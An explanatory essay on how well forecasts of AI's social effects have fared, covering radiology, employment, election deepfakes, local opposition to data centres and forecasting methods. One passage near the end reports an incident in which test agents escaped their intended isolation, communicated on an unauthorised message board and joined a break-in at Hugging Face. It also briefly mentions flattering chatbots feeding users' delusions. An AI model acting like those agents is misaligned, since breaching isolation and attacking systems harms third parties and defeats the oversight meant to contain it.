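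Cotra also forecast that optimists about AI would still outnumber pessimists by about four points at the end of 2026. In the Quinnipiac poll, more people expected AI to do harm than good in their daily lives. That poll's wording differs from that of the poll Cotra had in mind, so the result doesn't settle the forecast. Cotra had also given a one in five chance that pessimists would lead by more than ten points.

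### A longer horizon

The respondents in the AI Digest survey followed AI closely and forecast only a year ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts up to several decades ahead. One question was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance, and the experts in the field gave it 8.6%. Models from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

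This question was about as purely technical as a question can be, with a fixed date and standard, and the forecasters were careful, yet their forecasts would earn Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. One question can't establish a hit rate, but this one is a reason not to conclude from the AI Digest survey that progress in AI is easy to foresee. The survey's respondents, forecasting in late 2024, could see a trend in mathematical ability that was much harder to see in 2022.

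### The State of AI Report's record

The AI Digest survey has only a handful of questions about people. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, offers many more. Since 2018 each edition has ended with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades them as hits, partial hits or misses. A partial hit counts as half. By July 2026 its authors had graded 59 predictions, and the 2026 edition graded ten more. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists every prediction with its topic and verdict, so the topic scores can be brought up to date:

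| Topic | Graded by July 2026 | Accuracy | Graded after the 2026 edition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 75% | 11 | 68% |
| Policy | 6 | 67% | 7 | 64% |
| Biology | 3 | 67% | 3 | 67% |
| Safety | 3 | 67% | 4 | 63% |
| Media | 3 | 67% | 5 | 50% |
| Research | 16 | 63% | 18 | 64% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% | 7 | 43% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% | 4 | 38% |

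(One prediction each about software tools and university courses makes up the total.)

The forecasters conclude that they predict the technology and its builders better than they predict dealmakers and governments. The figures fit that conclusion only loosely, because policy, which is largely about governments, scored as well as research, though one of its three hits was a forecast that global AI governance would make little progress, which is close to predicting no change. The samples are also so small that a single verdict in geopolitics or investment moved the July figure by as much as 25 points.

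Predictions about industry and research scored well and those about hardware scored badly, but these topic names don't show which predictions were technical and which were social. All eight hardware predictions concerned companies, markets or governments, and none was about how fast or cheap a chip would be. They included the stock market value of the Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-making machines, and whether the chip designer NVIDIA would complete its purchase of Arm.

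Of the 69 predictions, 18 are clearly technical, 47 are clearly social and four are mixtures under the definitions used here. Twelve of the technical predictions (67%) were full hits, compared with 20 of the social ones (43%). With half credit for partial hits, the scores are 69% and 53%. The 24-point gap in full hits is large, but with so few technical predictions, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in 12. Anyone sorting the predictions now can also see how they were scored, which may influence borderline choices.

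The wording of the predictions probably accounts for some of the gap. Four of the 12 technical hits predicted a "breakthrough", such as a significant one by a lab in China, without saying what would count as one. The social misses often included a number, such as ASML reaching a value of $500 billion, or American and Chinese companies spending more than $5 billion on European machine-learning firms.

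The forecasters grade their own predictions and publish a reason for each verdict so that readers can object. Some verdicts are generous. In 2021 they predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best existing accuracy with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They counted a model with about a fifth of the parameters and slightly lower accuracy as a hit. If it counts as a miss, the technical hit rate falls to 61%. They were also generous in scoring a social forecast, that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the American chart or Spotify's list of the year's top hits. Their evidence was a song released before the prediction and another that reached number 27 in Germany.

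The State of AI Report describes its misses as more often about timing than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked the forecast a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Its 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model also missed and later came true. The chip forecast, which came true about three years late, depended on a government choosing a policy, while the spending forecast needed only a company willing to spend more on something that companies were already doing.

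## Forecasts of AI's effects on radiology, employment, elections and local politics

Surveys with many scored questions can show how often forecasters are right about AI, but each question usually tests only one step between an invention and its effects. Some well-known forecasts covered more of the steps, which makes it easier to see where they went wrong. The table applies the five questions to four cases.

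| Forecast | Got right | Went wrong | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will soon make radiologists unnecessary (2016) | Whether it can be built, and roughly how good it would get | What hospitals would use it for | Whether employers will need fewer junior radiologists |
| Computers could take over 47% of American jobs (2013) | That computers would master many more tasks | Which jobs computers could do | Which employers will adopt AI, and how many jobs they will cut |
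| AI will flood the 2024 elections with deception | How good and cheap the fakes would get | Who would adopt them by 2024 | What the fakes do to voters' trust |
| What AI will do to society (most forecasts before 2025) | In some cases, the growing need for computing power | Left out voters' resistance to data centres | Whether that resistance will slow AI |

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Inside Story quotes him comparing radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

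The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates the technical prediction of how well a program will read scans from the advice, which depends on all five questions. An American who entered medical school in 2016 would have finished training as a radiologist in 2025 or 2026 and would then want about 30 years of work.

The technical prediction has held up fairly well. According to Knowable Magazine, AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other, a program first scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the rest. With the program's help, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers.

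A forecast of five years was too short, but ten was about right for many kinds of image. Under the rule Mullins used for old forecasts, which allows an error of 30% of the horizon, a ten-year forecast made in 2016 would count as correct if the event happened between 2023 and 2029. But radiologists also take biopsies and advise other doctors, which a program that reads mammograms does not do.

The profession has grown anyway. The Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the national supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology jobs will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.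 But the Mayo Clinic is one rich hospital, and the other two figures are forecasts. Pay is better evidence, because employers seldom pay very high salaries for a skill they are about to stop needing. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

Hinton's advice made sense only if the number of scans stayed about the same. If AI cuts the time a radiologist spends on each scan by 30%, hospitals need 30% fewer radiologists for the same number of scans. But if the number of scans rises by 43%, they need as many radiologists as before. Radiology experts told CNN that doctors are ordering more imaging and that the population is ageing. The 1908 article on battery trucks made the same mistake about the volume of goods.

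Institutions also mattered, because an American hospital still needs a doctor to take responsibility for the report, and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, pays for that doctor's interpretation. According to The Decoder, Hinton now thinks the general direction of the forecast was right, but that AI makes radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them.

At least one employer has used AI in a way closer to what Hinton expected. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes iKang Healthcare, which runs more than 150 preventive medicine branches in China and interprets 7 to 8 million images a year. iKang had AI do the first reading of its images and cut the number of radiologists. This was probably easier for iKang because a chain that screens mostly healthy people has many routine images and can split the reading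 into stages.

The radiology forecast was therefore wrong about how hospitals would use the technology. They adopted it, but most used it to help radiologists get through more work. A student who took Hinton's advice in 2016 missed a very well-paid career. That doesn't settle what a student should do in 2026, because the iKang case suggests that junior radiologists are most at risk.

### Employment

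In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford University, published *The Future of Employment*, which became famous for its estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. With the help of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then rated how much each occupation required nine things that computers found hard, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. They fitted a statistical model to the ratings and labels, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne called any occupation above 70% high risk, and these occupations employed 47% of American workers.

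The 47% figure depends heavily on the 70% cutoff, because the total includes every worker in an occupation with a 71% probability of automation but none in an occupation with a 69% probability.

Many people repeated the figure as a forecast of mass unemployment. Frey and Osborne had asked only whether computers could do the work, and suggested that they might be able to within "a decade or two". They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", since this would also depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and political resistance.

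Frey and Osborne never forecast a fall in total employment or in the number of accountants and auditors, and their two decades last until 2033. The figure looks bad so far if it is read as a forecast of job losses. American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and about 159 million in 2025. The number of accountants and auditors, whose work had a 94% chance of automation in the model, grew from about 1.3 million in 2012 to about 1.6 million in 2024.

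Some of the technical forecasts in "The Future of Employment" were wrong. The paper gave writers and software developers only about a 4% probability of automation because its model treated originality as a barrier to computers, but language models now write both prose and working code. It gave doctors a probability below 1%, which conflicted with Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that computers take over tasks more often than whole occupations. People with the same job title may do different work, and most people in a "high risk" occupation spend part of the day on work that is hard to automate. Using data on what individual workers did, they put the share of American jobs at high risk at 9%. Radiology fits their argument, since programs learned to read scans and the occupation survived.

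The best American evidence on what has happened since comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data on millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. This gap was 13% in the first version of the study, in August 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

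A 19% gap can include jobs that were never created as well as jobs that disappeared, so it does not mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. Suppose exposed and less-exposed occupations each employed 100 young people in 2022, and the less-exposed ones now employ 110. A 19% gap means that the exposed ones employ about 89, which is 11 fewer than in 2022 and 21 fewer than the less-exposed ones.

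Critics have questioned how much of the gap AI explains (Lichtenberg, 2026). American interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and software companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back at about the time ChatGPT appeared. However, the 2025 version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper still found a gap after allowing for changes that affected each firm as a whole. A company-wide hiring freeze would not produce that gap, but it could still appear if firms had hired too many young programmers in particular.

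Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Hiring changes long before headcount does. If a tenth of a firm's staff leave in a year and it replaces four fifths of them, its headcount falls by 2%.

Brookings describes research on AI and the labour market as still at an early stage. It is too early to say how many jobs employers will cut, but the pattern so far differs from what Frey and Osborne led people to expect. They found that the risk of automation fell as wages and education rose, and their model did not consider age. If AI caused the American gap, the first people it harmed include young office workers, some of them well paid, whose older colleagues have kept their jobs.

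### Elections

In January 2024, in a year when countries with about half the world's population held elections, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world. It also said AI was amplifying distorted information that could destabilise societies, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

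The same month, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. A New Orleans magician had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1 (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*). The warnings were therefore right about the technology before voting had properly begun, since anyone could make a convincing fake for almost nothing.

The predicted surge of AI-made election misinformation did not happen in 2024. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's main elections. Most of the political deepfakes in a database kept by researchers at Purdue University were satire. American intelligence agencies found that AI had not revolutionised foreign influence operations, which more often used actors in staged videos.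 Trump's false claim that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets spread without AI, although AI-made images soon followed.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. They judged half of them not to be deceptive and estimated that the others would have been cheap to make without AI, according to a summary quoted in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, by the security researcher Schneier. Such counts miss any fake that nobody recognised. But it seems unlikely that an unrecognised fake changed many votes, because it would have had to reach many people without any journalist or opponent exposing it.

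Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. They reasoned that people share false claims that suit what they already believe, and that making such claims easier to produce changes little when they are already plentiful. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* similarly argued that people had overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes. So good forecasts of this social effect were available, and they came from asking what people would want the technology for.

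The warnings may also have helped prevent what they predicted. Merton called this kind of prediction a suicidal prophecy. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, and the federal government banned AI-generated voices in robocalls within weeks of the New Hampshire calls. The consultant behind those calls faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. OpenAI and Meta said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. Daniel Schiff, one of the Purdue researchers, thinks this attention mattered. Attention can't be the whole explanation, though, since Meta's tool easily made pictures that supported the story about pets, and the other kinds of deception needed no AI.

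Candidates who tried AI openly in 2024 also found little use for it. One company made hundreds of thousands of AI robocalls for about a dozen campaigns. Fewer than one in ten people picked up, and most of those who answered one candidate's calls hung up within seconds, according to The New York Times' *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024).

Two years later the position on adoption was quite different. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, identifies AI-made ads from news reports, disclaimers and its own viewing, then adds up what sponsors paid to show them. Its counts, and a later total that Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported, show how fast the practice spread:

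| Count published or ending | Ads found | Spending on showing them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 campaign | Not given | Under $50,000 |
| Late May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million |
| After the November vote | Not given | $187 million |

The money bought airtime and online placement, and the total includes everything spent on placing an ad even if AI supplied only a shot of a handshake. But the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) describes its totals as an undercount, because no federal law requires sponsors to disclose AI and the project's researchers cannot always detect it. The sum, $187 million, is also less than 2% of the roughly $10.8 billion that the advertising tracker AdImpact had projected for all political ads.

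Campaigns had been able to make such ads for a couple of years. According to Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, campaigns adopt new techniques slowly because they worry about how their own supporters will react, and Republican voters were readier to accept AI because their leaders had praised it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 88% of the spending up to October. If Ridout is right, campaigns waited for norms to change, and a forecaster who looked only at the price and quality of the fakes would have predicted adoption too early.

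David Kanevsky, a political consultant quoted by NOTUS, expected campaigns to use AI in the background, without it appearing in the ads that voters see. That was an accurate description of the 2024 campaigns but not of those in 2026.

Forecasts about the use of AI in elections are harder to score, because the 2024 warnings were mainly about deception by anonymous people and foreign governments, whereas many of the 2026 ads came from candidates and party groups acting under their own names. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave a speech about God and gender that the real Talarico never gave. More than 70% of the videos found by October had no notice that AI had helped make them.

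Sponsors who leave out a notice aren't always trying to fool viewers. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it for promotion, to limit legal and reputational risks. Few viewers can have thought the crayon was real. Ridout worries that voters may absorb a false claim even when they know the pictures are fake, or may stop believing anything. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts also worry voters will doubt what is real. Trump had already taken advantage of such doubt in 2024, when he falsely claimed that a real photograph of the crowd at a rally for his opponent, Kamala Harris, was AI-generated.

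Talarico won his race, and Republicans lost heavily elsewhere. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI. The election results are weak evidence about the ads' effect, since Republicans, who used them most, may have lost for unrelated reasons and might have done worse without them. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to show the ads to randomly chosen voters and compare their opinions with those of voters who had not seen them.

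The warnings therefore predicted adoption about two years too early. They were wrong as forecasts for 2024, and anyone who gave them a high probability should get a poor Brier score. No good evidence has appeared in either election for the larger claim that AI-made deception would change results or destabilise societies. The effect on trust is still uncertain, and it would develop too slowly to be determined from a single campaign.

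### Local politics

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI and other online services. Only one town sided with the developers, according to CNBC and Bloomberg reports collected in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). That town was Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

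Ohio had 21 of the data centre measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that approved outright bans and four that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts of power. Voters complained about water, electricity, noise and land, and Mahoney also reports anger over utility bills and pollution.

Towns where opponents are well organised are more likely to hold such votes, so 40 wins out of 41 exaggerates national opposition. Still, Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans and 63% of Republicans opposed building data centres in their area. At the time, hardly anyone named technology when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem, so a forecaster who relied on that question would have had no warning of this opposition.

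Most earlier forecasts of AI's social effects missed this local opposition. Frey and Osborne mentioned political resistance, but only to job losses. The election warnings were about deception. The AI Digest survey had a question about public concern in general but none about local opposition. *AI 2027* predicted a backlash, but not neighbours voting on a building. Its protest of 10,000 people against AI in Washington in late 2026 appears in a passage about jobs.

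The failure to forecast local opposition to data centres counts as a long-range omission, and the information needed to forecast it was available. In 2018 OpenAI published an analysis showing that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had been doubling every three to four months. Anyone who expected this to continue could have worked out that AI would need enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity, and people have fought airports, motorways and power stations for generations. Forecasters seem to have thought of AI as software and overlooked the people who would live near its buildings. This is easier to see now, but companies had been building data centres for about two decades with few public fights, so a forecast of "no change" would also have looked sensible in 2018.

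Closer to the event, several people did predict that data centres would affect elections. Data centres had already become an election issue in Prince William County, Virginia, where the chair of the county board lost a primary in 2023 after supporting a large development. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In October 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that local opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway some elections in 2026. The following month, after Democrats won in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia, *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) suggested that data centres could be a sleeper issue in 2026.

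Even then the scale was hard to judge. In April 2026 the Milwaukee suburb of Port Washington voted by about two to one to restrict future data centres. *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes the referendum as the first of its kind and suggests that ballot measures could become a powerful tool for opponents. That month Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five measures for the whole year, one of which would have allowed development. By November there were 41, perhaps partly because activists elsewhere had copied a method that worked.

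The State of AI Report's claim that data centres would sway elections is harder to check than the ballot measures. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called his opponent "the face of data centers", and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes Democrats campaigning on the issue throughout Texas. But Democrats also did well where data centres were not an issue, so it is hard to say how many votes they moved.

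How the votes will affect AI is also unknown. Talarico wants to end a Texas tax exemption for data centres, projected to cost the state nearly $3.3 billion, and the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during her campaign for a pause on building them until the legislature could act. The local measures apply only where they passed, so developers can try other towns, though they may face similar votes there.

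## What follows for forecasting AI's effects on governance and culture

Most of the towns that restricted data centres in 2026 did so after companies had been building them for about two decades. David Collingridge, a British academic who studied technology policy, thought such delays were typical. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a new technology is easy to change, but people do not yet know enough about its harms to justify changing it. In a passage reproduced in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he wrote that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

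Croy (1996) recounts one of Collingridge's examples, the car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Now the harms are well known, but cars are hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a new technology is still changing, and that its effects appear only as people use it widely and build their lives around it.

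Reliable social forecasts would remove Collingridge's dilemma, because a government could act while the technology was still easy to change. Collingridge did not expect to get such forecasts, so he looked for a way to make decisions without them.

### Keeping decisions reversible

Collingridge advised people to choose decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the damage is small, and they can soon repair it. This favours keeping several options open and choosing technologies that come in small units, with low fixed costs and short lead times. His examples of the opposite included nuclear power stations, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle.

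Croy objects that reversibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much of it to buy without a forecast. Suppose a city wants an AI system to sort benefit claims. It can buy one outright, or pay $1 million more for a contract it can cancel. If the system turns out to be a mistake, undoing the purchase will cost $10 million and cancelling the contract will cost $2 million. The contract saves $8 million if the system is a mistake, so it is worth the extra $1 million if the chance of a mistake is above one in eight.

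Croy is right that the city needs a forecast, but that forecast is much easier to make than a prediction of what the mistake will be. The $10 million is harder to estimate, since nobody in 1908 could have put a price on smog. Croy's proposal is more modest than Collingridge's. When several versions of a technology are under development, Croy thinks some of them should be reversible.

Some parts of AI pass Collingridge's test because they are easy to reverse. In July 2025, after an update, the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Its owners took it down, reversed the update and soon put it back, though *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, says that millions of people went on trusting its answers. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them and nobody can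 recall the copies.

Data centres fail every part of the test because they are large, expensive and slow to build, and they need special power supplies. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in the energy industry, in which companies built power stations for the demand they expected, and consumers then used the extra electricity. Companies that build data centres for expected demand will have the same reason to find customers for them.

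A fast-moving technology also gives people less time to discover mistakes. The first version of the payroll study that found a gap in young Americans' employment appeared in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT. If the number of users doubles every year and evidence of harm takes three years to collect, the technology will have eight times as many users by the end of that time.

Still, people can know about a harm while there is time to do something about it. In the 1920s Americans knew how deadly cars were, but the motoring groups won anyway, so a more accurate forecast might not have changed the result. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge recognised obstacles of this kind. He thought that competition between firms or countries narrows the options people consider, and that experts become attached to the technology they work on.

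### Whether institutions still set the pace

How long that period lasts for AI depends on how quickly its effects follow from its abilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who correctly predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse in 2024, expect the effects to take decades. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, the decision to use them, and their spread through society, which may require new laws, norms and ways of organising work. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities improve very fast.

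"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main precedent for slow adoption. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned buildings and jobs around it. The paper also cites a review of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Safety is a major reason. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests, partly because the data recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.

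The AI Futures Project replies that these examples come from the most cautious users, while the boldest users will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which they could do without their hospitals buying anything. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The project thinks AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with AI companies, more than a year earlier than *AI 2027* had imagined.

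The two sides even disagree about how widely people use AI now. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Question wording probably explains much of the difference between 76% and 12%, as it did with the polls on public concern about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day.

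A stronger version of the contrary case is that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, could do some of the adopting and organising. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 443* (2026) that parts of the internet were filling up with AI systems that run accounts and talk to one another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

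The agents broke in without any company choosing that use of the technology or any customer adopting it. But they were taking part in a test of hacking, so the incident is weak evidence of how fast agents could reorganise a hospital or a tax office. Ordinary work seems harder. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who covers AI, describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and says models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. The institutional response came from people. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the break-in, according to the Los Angeles Times.

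By late 2026 the evidence favoured Narayanan and Kapoor on large organisations. American hospitals had not cut radiologists, payroll data showed no widespread job losses, and political campaigns had taken about two years to start using AI-made ads on a large scale. The evidence favoured the AI Futures Project on individuals who can act without permission. A forecaster should therefore ask who has to agree before a use can spread. A doctor can consult a chatbot without asking anyone, but a hospital that wants to replace the doctor with software needs its lawyers, insurers and regulators to agree.

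If agents did take over adoption and use, forecasting the effects might become easier because there would be fewer human decisions to predict. The imaginary forecaster who gets each question right 80% of the time would have three uncertain links instead of five, and the chance of a correct forecast about institutions would rise from 33% to 51%. But the forecaster would also need to predict the agents, which have only a very short track record, and would have less time to notice an error.

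Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of AI's social effects have so far been less accurate than forecasts of the technology, as is usual. They found the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" eerily accurate, but judged that its social predictions mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded in a discussion with one of them. However, they disagree with Kokotajlo about AI and give no score for his predictions. They also note that AI companions, and the delusions some users developed while talking to flattering chatbots, surprised most observers. Their earlier book had warned of chatbots' effects on mental health, but they admit that giving such a warning is easier than predicting which problems will appear.

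### Laws can be dated, habits have to be measured

Governance and culture both belong to the fifth question, about institutions and norms, but they pose different problems for forecasters. Governance forecasts are easy to check, because laws pass on known dates, courts publish their rulings, and officials count votes. For example, anyone could check a forecast that a country will require AI companies to report accidents by 2028. The outcomes are hard to predict because few people decide them. A forecaster who knows how 96 of 100 senators will vote may still not know whether a bill will pass.

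Someone who correctly predicts that laws will pass can easily be wrong about their effects. Many American states had passed laws on AI in elections by 2024, yet most of the AI-made campaign videos that researchers found in 2026 carried no notice telling voters that AI had been used.

Culture involves millions of people, so single decisions matter less, but somebody has to measure it. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people a year whether it is acceptable to have an AI companion as well as a spouse, and about half say yes. The standard error of the change between two such polls is

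√(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) = 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. A change has to exceed about 4.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If opinion moves by one point a year, the two polls must be more than four years apart to show it.

Polls that track cultural change must use the same wording each time, and the first has to take place before the change. Nobody can now ask people in 2015 how they felt about something they had not heard of. Forecasters can often use existing records for governance, but for culture the most useful step may be to start asking a few questions now and repeat them over time.

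### A forecast for each question

A forecaster can make claims about AI's effects on governance or culture easier to check by answering the five questions separately. The table below does this for the prediction that AI will cause a wave of tax fraud. The probabilities are invented, and each forecast assumes that the ones above it have come true.

| Question | Forecast | Probability if the earlier ones come true | Probability that all come true so far |
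|---|---|---|---|
| Can it be built? | AI agents complete ordinary tax returns as accurately as paid preparers by 2028 | 90% | 90% |
| How good and cheap will it get? | A return costs under $10 | 80% | 72% |
| Who will adopt it? | A tenth of taxpayers use an agent in 2030 | 50% | 36% |
| What will they use it for? | Those taxpayers under-report their income more than others do | 40% | 14% |
| How will institutions respond? | The tax authority makes AI tax agents register by 2032 | 50% | 7% |

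Someone who finds every step plausible may be surprised that the chance of the fraud is only 14%. If it never happens, readers can use the table to tell whether the agents worked poorly, taxpayers ignored them or users stayed honest, which they couldn't do with a forecast of "a wave of tax fraud".

The registration rule is more likely than 7%, however, because a government can adopt it out of fear even if the earlier forecasts fail. If the chance of the rule in that case is 20%, its total probability is 0.14 × 0.5 + 0.86 × 0.2, or about 24%. American states, for example, passed laws against election deepfakes before many such deepfakes had appeared. So forecasts about laws need not be as uncertain as the long chain suggests.

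Making a question precise can also make it less useful for forecasting social effects. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a question about when AI will reach "human-machine intelligence parity", and its forecasters gave a 95% chance that this would happen by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the question defines parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. That makes it easy to settle, but the answer provides very little evidence about whether AI will replace professional workers.

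### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Governments mostly want to know what will happen if they act. A forecaster can give two figures, such as the share of AI agent users who cheat if the tax authority makes them liable for their agents' errors, and the share who cheat if it does not. This also partly addresses the problem of reflexivity, because the forecast includes the reaction it might provoke.

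A forecaster can predict how much cheating there will be if a government tightens a rule and how much if it doesn't. Only one of these forecasts can be scored, because the government will either change the rule or leave it alone. Even if both are accurate, they can mislead. Governments are more likely to tighten rules where cheating is already rising, so a good forecaster may predict more cheating under the strict rule than under the lax one. A minister could wrongly conclude from this that strict rules cause cheating. Comparing similar places that adopt different rules helps to isolate a rule's effect, and works best when the places that get the rule first are chosen at random.

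Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that probabilities are much use for the largest AI risks. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from many earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but neither method works for an AI catastrophe. They recommend policies that help whatever happens, such as protecting whistleblowers, requiring accident reports and building early warning systems. Their objection is weaker for narrower questions. Legislatures have regulated many products, so a forecaster estimating the chance of a reporting law within three years can count similar cases.

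### Watching what is already happening

Early warning depends on measuring a technology's effects as they happen, so that mistakes are discovered sooner. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews examined four technologies, including the sedative thalidomide, which caused birth defects, and Facebook's news feed. He concluded that society is often playing catch-up, trying to prevent harm after a technology is introduced but before it spreads widely. He also cites a hospital where more patients died after it introduced a computer system for entering doctors' orders, because the system, which was meant to reduce medical errors, did not work as expected in real conditions.

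For AI, a count of people who have tried a product is a poor indicator. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but by the estimate Narayanan and Kapoor cite, this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. A government could track hours of use, and whether the AI assists a worker or does the whole job. They warn that existing records of AI incidents come from news reports, so they mostly show what journalists find interesting. Companies' own announcements need checking as well, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argued in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*

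Indicators cannot reveal an effect that nobody has thought to measure, but they can help forecasters check whether events are following the predicted order. For example, if tax agents become cheap and popular but the tax authority finds no rise in errors, a forecaster can lower the estimate for fraud before anyone drafts a rule.

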